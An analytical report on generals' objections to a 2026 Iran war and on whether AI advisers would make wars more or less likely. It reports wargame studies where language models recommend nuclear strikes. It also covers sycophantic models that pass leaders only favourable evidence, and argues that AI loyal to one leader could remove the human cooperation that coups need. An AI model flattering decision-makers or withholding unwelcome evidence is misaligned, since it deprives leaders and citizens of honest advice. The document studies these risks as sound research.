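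In August, Hegseth and military commanders disagreed about how long to continue Iran war operations. Hegseth ordered some forces to stay in the Middle East through September and others into 2027. His orders and the commanders' responses are recorded in a classified document, which people familiar with it described anonymously to the Washington Post. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the Post's story as *Military leaders warn Hegseth against extending Iran war operations* (2026).

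The commanders responsible for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America, and the Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, each entered a "non-concur", meaning that they disagreed with the order but would carry it out. Caudle wrote that the Navy could not sustain its support for a war with no expected end date, and that barely a quarter of its destroyers were ready to deploy. The European and Latin American commanders said that lending ships and surveillance aircraft had weakened their ability to defend the United States itself. Army and Air Force leaders agreed to the extension but warned of significant risk.

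In NOTUS's *Pentagon Pushes Back on Report of Military Concerns About Iran*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called much of the Post's reporting inaccurate but did not deny that commanders raise such objections. He said that "non-concurs are standard" and that Hegseth sees them constantly. One of the Post's sources agreed that commanders often discuss risk, but said that some were franker than usual this time.

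Commanders who record an objection through the official channel and then carry out the order are working, not shirking. The leak is different because it put public pressure on Hegseth, but commanders, their staffs and civilian officials could all have seen the document, so any of them could have leaked it.

Van Evera expected officers to favor prolonging stalemated wars, but these officers wanted the opposite. Their reasons were partly organizational. The three regional commanders who objected were losing ships and aircraft to Central Command, and they would have to answer for any failure in their own regions. An officer with no responsibilities outside the Middle East might have judged the same extension differently. Caine had reportedly raised a similar concern before the war, objecting in September 2025 that a draft of the National Defense Strategy underplayed the Chinese threat.

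The shortages also help explain why the commanders did not ask for a larger effort. By August, escalation would have used up interceptors that protected American bases, and the commanders had to prepare for other possible wars.

Objecting may also have put their careers at risk. Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026) cites a count of more than two dozen top officers dismissed under Hegseth, and reports that he had removed at least 45 others from promotion lists that year. PBS's *Hegseth asks Army's top uniformed officer to step down* (2026) reports that in April, during the war, he asked the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, to step down. If officers expect to be punished for unwelcome advice as well as for shirking, they have a reason to keep quiet. Four senior officers still objected in writing, though in a classified document.

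### The war in December 2026

Hegseth's extension stood, and the war continued through the autumn. On November 12 Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal with Iran. Croucher (2026), in *Trump says no Iran deal*, notes that such statements from Trump have often not lasted long. The article also notes that Qatar had proposed a plan for Washington to lift the blockade and for Iran to admit nuclear inspectors and reopen the strait.

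Neither side had accepted such an exchange by early December. Iran claimed on December 3 that another oil tanker had struck a mine in the strait, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Central Command said the blockade had redirected 163 commercial vessels, and Trump boasted that it was working "without even using major force". The next day he said the United States was "waiting" for Iran and could finish it off at any time. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump* reports that he did not say what he was waiting for or whether he would accept Pakistan's offer to host talks.

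Trump went to war despite Caine's warnings in February, and he did not end it after the objections in August. But by early December he had not resumed the full-scale bombing that worried Caine in July. Most of the officers whose advice became public opposed escalating or prolonging the war, with unnamed officers in Central Command the main exception. Trump has settled on a long blockade, which depends on the Navy, and Caudle said the Navy could not keep supporting a war with no end date.

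## Do AI models advise more or less force than human officers do?

The staffs of the officers who advised Trump on Iran already used AI systems. There is little direct evidence on whether such systems would recommend more or less force than the officers would. Researchers have tested many models in simulated crises but have seldom given human experts the same task, and the main study that did so used models that are now badly out of date.

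### What military staffs use AI for

In December 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, opened GenAI.mil, a website where its civilians, contractors and military personnel can use commercial AI language models. The site first offered a version of Google's Gemini. According to the Department of War (2026), more than 1.6 million people had used it by late June and had set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The department added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August, when Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million.

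Much of this is office work. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* mentions tasks from writing job descriptions to preparing reports for Congress. In June the department added a tool for searching its policies. The same article says 1.5 million people use the site every day, but the department's figure counts everyone who has ever used it.

The site's early tools were not cleared for secret war plans. The department approved Gemini for sensitive but unclassified information (Air Force Personnel Center, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*) and ChatGPT for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). That limit is starting to lift. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* describes programs announced in May for classified networks, and ExecutiveGov reports that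 a Pentagon task force will place technical experts in operational units to support battlefield decisions.

Other systems are already closer to the fighting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data to help officers identify targets. Central Command reportedly used it in the Iran war to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Before 2026, twenty people in an Army corps used it to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. Systems of this kind can also draft courses of action, the alternative plans that officers present to a commander, though most are still in development. A March 2026 Washington Post headline, cited in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), described the language model Claude as "central to U.S. campaign in Iran".

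None of these accounts describes a language model advising a president on whether to start or widen a war. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even if they keep that promise, a model that summarizes the intelligence or drafts the options could influence such a decision.

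### Models against human experts

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as decision makers for rival countries. Over a simulated 14-day crisis, the models chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over a simulation, and there was no predictable pattern. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. No humans played, so the experiment cannot show whether officers would have escalated less.

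*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 experts who had backgrounds in universities, government, intelligence and the military. The experts were divided into 48 teams, and each team advised the president during a standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, 80 times in each version of the test. The game had two rounds and 21 possible actions. Between the rounds, an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

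This study's results are mixed, though some later papers cite it as showing that models are much more aggressive than experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. In the first round, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

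Aggression was clearest in the second round, when 65 percent of the human expert teams that had tried to calm the crisis in the first round took aggressive actions, compared with 73 percent of such teams for GPT-4 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. With so few human teams, the true figure for experts could be from about 50 to 78 percent, so the gap with GPT-4 could easily be due to chance.

The models in this experiment were also imitating experts, not giving their own advice. Lamparth and colleagues told each model to simulate a team of people as accurately as possible, so a difference from the real teams may only mean that the model imitated them poorly. The conversations were unrealistic because the simulated experts rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. The researchers called this "farcical harmony". In the records of presidents'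 meetings that Jost and colleagues studied, people disagreed openly nearly two-thirds of the time.

### Would a model start a war?

Both of those studies began in the middle of a crisis, whereas *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested the decision to start a war. The main experiment asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to act as the leader of a nuclear-armed power and score from 0 to 100 whether to order an invasion within a month. The question covered five kinds of war and seven considerations, such as the odds of victory and the expected deaths, each set to high or low. Chupilkin ran each of the 640 resulting versions 100 times.

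The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the scores were above 50. Strong public support raised the score by about 26 points and good odds of a quick victory by about 23. Each of the main negative consequences, including military deaths, civilian deaths and international condemnation, lowered it by only 5 to 10. If the effects add up, the model scored an invasion at about 59 on average when victory was likely and the public approved, and at about 11 when neither was true.

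Officers respond to some of the same considerations as the models. Lin-Greenberg found they were less likely to recommend force when the public opposed it. But the officers surveyed in 1998 and 1999 were lukewarm about humanitarian missions, while GPT-4o mini scored a humanitarian intervention slightly higher than a preemptive war (36 versus 33). The scenarios may explain the difference, because the humanitarian one was an air campaign without ground troops and the preemptive one was a full invasion.

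Other models scored very differently. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, averaged about 2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 39. These differences do not carry over well to other tests. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 foreign policy scenarios, varying the countries involved to produce more than 66,000 questions. In the escalation scenarios, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the most cautious models. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the most aggressive when they had only two options, and all three recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time.

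In the same benchmark, all seven models usually favored some intervention in other countries' affairs. The researchers counted disaster relief and humanitarian aid as intervention along with military force, so a model could be rated interventionist without favoring force.

### One model in three nuclear crises

Three experiments from 2026 tested newer models on nuclear weapons, and all of them included OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

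For their nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 scenarios, 76 of which concerned escalation. The models answered every version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios they could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 percent (GLM-4.7), but nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

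In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total, and in each turn both sides chose an action without seeing the other's choice. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

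In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on the last move of a board game about a resource called "oranium". Each model advised the only side with nuclear weapons, and the instructions said that its leaders expected it to win. Touchent ran each version 30 times. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most or all runs, even when their side was already winning easily.

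| Experiment | Task for GPT-5.2 | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions to a state | Under 2 percent of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state through a long crisis | 17 percent of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state in a crisis that ends on a set turn | Every game |
| Touchent | Advise a side whose leaders expect to win a board game | 93 to 100 percent of runs |

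These rates are not strictly comparable. A game has many turns, so it gives a model more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does. The 17 percent is also only one of the six games GPT-5.2 played without a deadline. But the model was the same, so differences this large must come mostly from the design of the experiments.

Touchent designed the game so that launching guaranteed victory and could not bring retaliation, and left civilians out of the instructions, to see whether a model would still hold back. Touchent presented the decision as a board game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Many people would also launch in a board game, which would reveal little about how they would advise a president.

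Payne's game also rewarded escalation, because a side that was behind at a deadline lost for good. GPT-5.2 was passive in long games but aggressive in short ones. This resembles what political scientists call "gambling for resurrection", in which leaders facing defeat take large risks to avoid it. However, the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

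No model made a concession in any of Payne's 21 games, although the players had eight ways to give ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The most accommodating choice the models made was to return to the starting position, which they did 7 percent of the time. When Admiral Cooper recommended halting the bombing around Hormuz, he was proposing less violence without a concession to Iran, and Payne's models also reduced their violence at times. A fair test of whether models are worse than officers at ending wars would need officers to play the same game.

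In an earlier study, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), Payne found that models chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 decisions. They took more risks when the scenario described the stakes as losses, as people also tend to do, but the riskier choice was usually to match the opponent's move instead of negotiating.

Low stakes also weaken experiments with people, but researchers can compare their results with records of real crises, such as the ones Betts used. Researchers have no similar record for models.

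### How stable is the advice?

AI models often change their advice when asked the same question again, with no new information. A general who did this would soon lose the president's confidence. In Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this least, at 13 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 most, at 42 percent.

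This instability could give staff officers a new way to shirk. An officer who disliked a model's first recommendation could ask again until it produced one he or she preferred, then show the president only that answer.

The advice also depends on which country the model is advising. On average, the eight models recommended a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear policies. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But for conventional force, the older models in the 2025 benchmark recommended more escalation to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia.

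Changing the wording had a smaller effect in the nuclear benchmark. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The other five models' choices did not change significantly.

The language a model reasons in can matter much more. In Touchent's game, when its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. When Touchent kept the English instructions but told the model to write out its analysis, the launch rate was 93 percent with analysis in English and 37 percent with analysis in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and millions of lives, although the instructions had not. Models that launched almost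 every time in English also did so in Japanese.

Whoever writes the options also influences the decision. In Jensen and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the more aggressive models when it had to choose between force and no force, but it mostly chose to threaten force when that was a third option. All seven models recommended major interventions less often when a smaller one was available. The military's three options for Afghanistan might therefore steer a model toward the middle one, as they were said to have steered Obama.

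In the 2024 wargame, Lamparth and colleagues described everyone on some simulated teams as "strict pacifists" and everyone on others as "aggressive sociopaths", and found no significant difference in how the teams acted. A president who asked one of those models to argue like a dove might not have received dovish advice. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but none of the later experiments repeated the test.

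### Does a model tell leaders what they want to hear?

Lamparth and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model's advice on force follows a leader's wishes. In some games they told the models that the president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 then became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, apparently because it gave the first two priorities much more weight than the third. GPT-4 and GPT-4o changed less. This shows that the models responded to orders, as a good staff officer should. None of the crisis experiments tested whether the advice changed when the president already wanted a war.

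Researchers have measured flattery much more thoroughly outside military settings, where they call it sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it agrees with the user's opinions, and whether it tries to protect the user's self-image, for instance by accepting a doubtful premise. That last habit could be the most dangerous in a war room. If a president asked how to win in two weeks, a flattering model might draw up a two-week plan without mentioning that the war would probably take longer.

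*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they could reliably answer and reports that a user's wrong opinion changed more answers when it came up over several rounds than when the user stated it once. Models also seem more flattering than people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study of personal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

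In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some people then discussed the decision with an AI model, which was flattering and made 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not used the AI. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent had expected them to move further apart.

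Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the arguments and facts on the other side, and discounted the flattery because they expected it. When they instructed the model to flatter more, the two sides converged less, but still ended up no further apart than people without AI. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, those models flattered about as much as the original model normally did, and flattery showed no upward trend over time.

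This is only partly good news for leaders who use AI, because the participants spent a short time on decisions that did not matter much to them. A president considering a war may have held an opinion for years and may return to the subject every day, which is closer to the repeated pressure that changed more of the models' answers. People who used AI less than weekly also benefited less from the advice, perhaps because they did not expect the flattery, and some leaders may use AI that rarely.

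### Do officers defer to machines?

A model's advice affects decisions only if people follow it. Kahn and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's academy for future officers, with 702 university-educated people of about the same age from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and were told it came from either an AI system or a human analyst. After seeing the advice, they could change their answer.

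In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent. Those figures seem to be percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the researchers considered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent.

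Training in AI may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice. The public, at 52 percent, did little better than guessing. The difference remained after the researchers also adjusted for skill at the task. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser, whether AI or human, had been extensively tested.

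Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that officers may trust machines too little. Too little trust can be deadly, as in 1988, when the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. But the 45 percent is probably too high. The number of trials in the analysis roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it.

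Identifying an aircraft is also different from deciding on a war. The cadets could look at the wing and see that the machine was wrong, but a president who reads that an invasion has a 70 percent chance of success has nothing similar to check, and may not learn whether the estimate was reasonable even after the war. And cadets in their early twenties are not much like generals, who have had decades to form their own opinions about when force works.

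Deference may also grow as AI improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people make more mistakes of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A staff that had repeatedly seen a model be right would have less reason to check its advice, even about whether to go to war.

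## What would change if advisers and staffs did only what the leader wanted?

If a president replaced the Joint Chiefs and their staffs with an obedient AI, the president would still decide whether to fight, and human troops would still do most of the fighting.

Most writing on AI and civil-military relations considers a milder change, in which officers keep their jobs and use AI themselves. Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, expects this to make officers harder to overrule. In 2003 Pentagon officials could dismiss General Shinseki's troop estimate for Iraq because it rested on his own judgment. Contradicting an AI system with a good record of such predictions would have been riskier. In War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, the political scientist Risa Brooks warns that officers could also shirk in new ways by hiding behind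 AI advice that nobody can explain. Both writers think civilians might respond by getting AI advisers of their own, so AI could strengthen either side, depending on whom it obeys.

### What an AI would keep, improve or lose

AI could improve the information a president gets, partly because it already does some staff work much faster than officers. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington 2026) describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system drew up plans for an operation in under a minute, and 97 percent of its solutions were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their solutions were viable. The comparison favored the AI because its vendor had cleaned up the data first, and experienced planners still had to finish the job. But a president could use such a system to check a suspicious estimate. Civilians who cannot tell whether an invasion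 needs 200,000 troops could have the AI repeat the calculation under different assumptions, and it would have no reason of its own to inflate the answer.

The improvement may be smaller for the questions that matter most before a war. *From Reliability to Fit* points out that nobody can know in advance whether a plan or an estimate of the enemy's intentions is right, and that people may still disagree afterward. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AI might make decisions more rational, but an AI that assumed the enemy was a rational actor might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An adversary might also learn to manipulate the AI.

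Recommendations would probably become less varied. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for what happens when people share a model and lose the differences in thinking that would help them notice what it misses. If five advisers each judge correctly 70 percent of the time whether a war would succeed, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be right 84 percent of the time. Five copies of a model that is right 70 percent of the time tend to make the same mistakes, so asking all five is little better than asking one. However, a single model that was right 90 percent of the time would do better than the five advisers, and real advisers' mistakes are often related too.

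In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect rival agencies to build their own AI systems, so a leader might get conflicting advice. The American intelligence community alone has 18 organizations. Separate systems would preserve some variety, but if they all obeyed the president, their goals would come from the same person. Most Cold War presidents, by contrast, heard from both hawks and doves.

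A president who wanted disagreement could ask for it. Small Wars Journal (2026) published a proposal to design AI as a "Chief Skeptic" that challenges national security leaders instead of agreeing with them. An obedient AI might do this better than a colonel who is afraid to object, and it could argue for a dozen positions in a few minutes. But the president could also turn it off, and because it would risk nothing by objecting, its objections wouldn't show strong belief the way a general's do when he opposes a war at the risk of dismissal.

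Advisers can lend a president their popularity, as Colin Powell did before the invasion of Iraq, or embarrass the president by withholding it. An AI could do neither, so the president would lose a source of political cover as well as an obstacle. Echevarria thinks systems that consistently outperformed human judgment would gain credibility with the public. A president might then publish a favorable AI estimate to win support for a war, though voters would have good reason to distrust a system that works for the president.

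The largest change might come in carrying out orders, because an AI staff would have no reason to deliberately delay a plan. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI systems loyal to one leader could remove this need. They write about coups, but a leader who starts an unpopular war needs much the same cooperation.

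Human staffs and troops can also refuse illegal orders. In 1968 the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and the Vietnamese villagers they were killing at My Lai. Probasco and Jang (2025) ask in War on the Rocks whether a drone could someday do the same. An obedient AI would intervene only if the leader wanted it to, or if its makers had built in limits that the leader could not remove. Firstpost reports that Anthropic tried to keep some limits by refusing to drop contract terms against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". A company can therefore resist a government much as officers might, and an AI with such limits would not fully obey the leader.

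A staff also keeps records and learns from its mistakes. Erskine and Miller describe researchers' warnings that AI could weaken a state's ability to learn, and could leave investigators without the meeting records that help them hold leaders responsible for illegal wars. An AI could keep complete logs, but the leader might control them. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on experience in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence community to warn that too much automation would erode a staff's critical thinking. A president who came to distrust the AI might then find few people able to replace it. To avoid this, Richards and Arrington would use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while largely keeping the people who coordinate that information and are accountable for it.

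### One hundred crises

A simple model shows how obedient AI could affect the number of wars. A leader faces 100 crises, and the leader's net gain from going to war in each is spread evenly from −50 to 50. The gain from escalating a war instead of leaving it is spread evenly over the same range and is independent of the gain from starting the war.

Suppose officers' resistance makes starting a war 15 points less attractive to the leader. The leader then starts a war only if the gain would otherwise be more than 15 points, which is true in 35 crises. If officers' pressure also makes leaving a war 10 points less attractive, the leader leaves only when leaving would otherwise be better by more than 10 points, and escalates the other 60 percent of the wars, or 21. With obedient AI, the leader faces neither the resistance nor the pressure, and so starts 50 wars and escalates 25 of them.

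| Advisers and staff | Cost of resistance | Cost of leaving | Wars started | Wars escalated | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who mainly resist starting wars | 15 | 10 | 35 | 21 | 60 percent |
| Officers who mainly resist leaving them | 5 | 20 | 45 | 31.5 | 70 percent |
| Obedient AI | 0 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 percent |

Compared with either group of officers, the AI leads to more wars, but a smaller share of them escalate. The total number of escalated wars can rise or fall. If r is the cost of resistance and p is the cost of leaving, there are more escalated wars with officers than with AI when

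(50 − r) × (50 + p) > 2,500

If resistance carries a penalty of 15, the penalty for leaving has to be more than about 21 for this to happen. If the penalty for resistance is only 5, a penalty of about 6 for leaving is enough. Research on officers' influence does not quantify either penalty, and both probably vary a lot between presidents.

The model's estimate of how many additional wars would escalate may be too high. In the first comparison, the 15 wars that only the leader with AI starts offer the smallest gains, from 0 to 15, so a leader might abandon them quickly. If half of the other 35 wars escalated but only a third of these 15 did, there would be 22.5 escalations instead of 25.

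The model measures gains to the leader, which may differ from gains to the country. Suppose every war is worth 15 less to the country than to the leader, because citizens bear more of the losses. Then the 35 wars that start despite officers' resistance all benefit the country, but the 15 that AI adds all harm it. If the leader's gains match the country's, officers' resistance instead prevents 15 wars that would have benefited the country.

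### Candid and flattering AI

In the model so far, the leader knows the gain from each war. Suppose instead that the leader's estimate is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. A leader who always overestimated by 20 would start 70 wars, and one who always underestimated by 20 would start 30, so the average is still 50. But ten of those 50 are wars that the leader would have avoided with accurate information, and the leader also stays out of ten that they would otherwise have started. A candid AI that removed the errors would change which wars start, but not the average number.

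Better information reduces the number of wars if war seldom brings a gain. Suppose the gain from war ranges from −80 to 20 and the error is 30 in either direction. The leader starts 50 wars when the estimates are too high and none when they are too low, an average of 25. With accurate estimates, the leader would start 20. This version is probably more realistic, since most crises end without war.

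A flattering AI errs toward what the leader wants to hear. Suppose it shifts each estimate in the original model by 10 in that direction.

| Obedient AI | Wars started | Wars escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 50 | 25 |
| Flattering, leader wants to fight and escalate | 60 | 36 |
| Flattering, leader wants to stay out and leave | 40 | 16 |

So advisers who flatter the leader make an eager one more warlike and a reluctant one more peaceful. But a reluctant leader who has started a war may want to hear that it was the right decision. If advisers then flattered the leader by favoring escalation, 24 of the 40 wars would escalate.

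An AI can flatter a leader without stating anything false. Suppose a president thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an enemy government would collapse soon after an invasion. The AI has three reports that point to a collapse and three that point the other way. Each report is twice as likely to appear if it is right than if it is wrong, so the six together should leave the president's estimate at 60 percent. But if the AI passes on only the three favorable reports, a president who thinks they are a fair sample should raise the estimate to 92 percent.

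*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats flattery as selecting evidence that fits what a person already believes. In its experiment, people grew more confident after getting examples from an ordinary AI model. Staff officers can also select which reports to pass on, but a president with several human advisers is more likely to hear about the ones left out.

A president who knew how much an AI skewed its answers could correct for it, but in practice the president would not know, and might not want to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted flattering models more and were more eager to use them again. Leaders who choose their own AI may therefore end up with a flattering one, much as some choose flattering generals. Conlon and Schwardmann found that even a flattering model made people more accurate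 on questions with a correct answer, but whether a war is worth fighting seldom has an answer that anyone can check.

Armies have started to treat flattery by AI as a military problem. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Chinese army's newspaper called models that alter facts to suit their users a "severe threat". *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) recommends training users as well as adjusting the models, because designers can never remove the problem completely. A president could also test an AI on forecasts that soon prove right or wrong, such as how a rival will respond to sanctions. A good record would be reassuring, but the AI's advice might still be biased toward a war that the president had wanted for years.

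### How much resistance would disappear?

The main reason to expect more wars is that a leader with obedient AI would not have to overcome officers' resistance. Some forms of that resistance are already rare. The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020) says no serving American general or admiral had resigned on principle in the previous twenty years, though some had retired early. Presidents may still fear threats to resign, like those Clinton faced.

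Leaks and testimony to Congress are much more common, and an AI would not leak or testify unless the president wanted it to. But the president's civilian aides would still read what the AI wrote, and any of them could leak it. A leaked forecast of failure from the president's own AI might do more political damage than a general's doubts, because the president could not accuse the AI of having its own agenda. Presidents might then stop asking for forecasts they would rather not see, and so lose much of the benefit of candid AI.

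Leaders can also reduce resistance without AI by choosing compliant officers or cutting the number of officers. In *The military may be top-heavy. Don't make things worse with hasty cuts*, Jacobson (2026) urges Congress to watch Hegseth's latest effort to reduce the number of generals and admirals. If officers already impose a penalty of only 5 at the start of a war and 10 at the end, the leader in the model starts 45 wars and escalates 27. Replacing those officers with AI would lead to five more wars but two fewer escalations. The effect of AI is therefore largest where officers are most independent.

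Voters and legislators also resist wars, because soldiers die in them, and replacing headquarters staff with AI would not prevent those deaths. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that replacing the soldiers would make war easier to accept at home. *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, an online essay, objects that remotely controlled vehicles would have the same effect. A country could automate its weapons without replacing its generals, or the reverse.

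### Better options and easier exits

Obedient AI might also prevent some wars or keep them smaller. Officers reportedly held back a middle option during the 2009 Afghan review, and obedient AI would have no reason to do that. A president who wanted something between a token force and a huge one could get a workable plan for it the same day.

However, good small options can make a leader more willing to use force. Suppose a president values staying out at 0, a full invasion at −5 and a week of air strikes at 10. The president stays out if officers insist that only the invasion would work, but orders the air strikes if an AI offers both options. That would be a better decision if the AI was right about the strikes, but Powell would have expected them to lead to more military action.

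A president with an AI staff would no longer have to win hawkish officers' support with concessions, such as more troops than the president thought necessary. But the president would also no longer have to make concessions to cautious officers. Without opposition from Weinberger and the Joint Chiefs, for example, Reagan might have given the marines a larger role in Lebanon.

Wars should also be easier to end when nobody delays the order to leave. *America's Broken Civil-Military Relationship Imperils National Security* says that the Pentagon deliberately slowed Donald Trump's first-term attempts to withdraw troops from battlefields around the world. In the model, this kind of pressure counts against leaving, and removing it lowers the share of wars that escalate.

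But a leader who looks ahead will also see that an easy exit makes a war less risky to start. In the model, a leader who can leave without a loss leaves half of the wars and escalates the rest for an average gain of 25, so being able to choose later is worth 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 before the war starts. If leaving brings a loss of 10, the leader leaves 40 percent of the wars and escalates the other 60 percent for an average gain of 20, so the choice is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 20 = 8.

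If the gains in the model already include the value of being free to leave a war, a leader who foresees the cautious officers' pressure will subtract another 4.5 from the gain of every war. Those officers then lower the gain at the start by 19.5 in total instead of 15, and the leader starts 30.5 wars instead of 35. The change matters more for the officers who mainly resist leaving. Their pressure lowers the value of being free to leave by 8, so the leader starts 37 wars and escalates about 26 of them, close to the 25 that escalate with AI. Officers who make wars hard to leave may therefore also deter leaders from starting them.

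### When the officers are the hawks

Officers have sometimes pressed for war, as German officers did before 1914, although everything so far assumes that they resist starting one. If refusing such officers would mean a loss of 10 for the leader, the leader will start any war that would mean a smaller loss, so 60 wars start. If leaving a war would also mean a loss of 10, 36 of the 60 escalate. With obedient AI, 50 wars would start and 25 would escalate.

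The same officers may be cautious about one kind of war and bold about another. Suppose that 50 of the crises are humanitarian emergencies and 50 are confrontations with major rivals. The leader loses 15 from officers' resistance to war in the first group, and 15 from refusing their demands for war in the second. The leader then starts 17.5 humanitarian wars and 32.5 wars with rivals. With obedient AI, the leader starts 25 of each. The total is the same, but fewer of the wars are against countries that can retaliate with great force. This is an optimistic case for AI, because officers have only sometimes been bolder than presidents toward major rivals.

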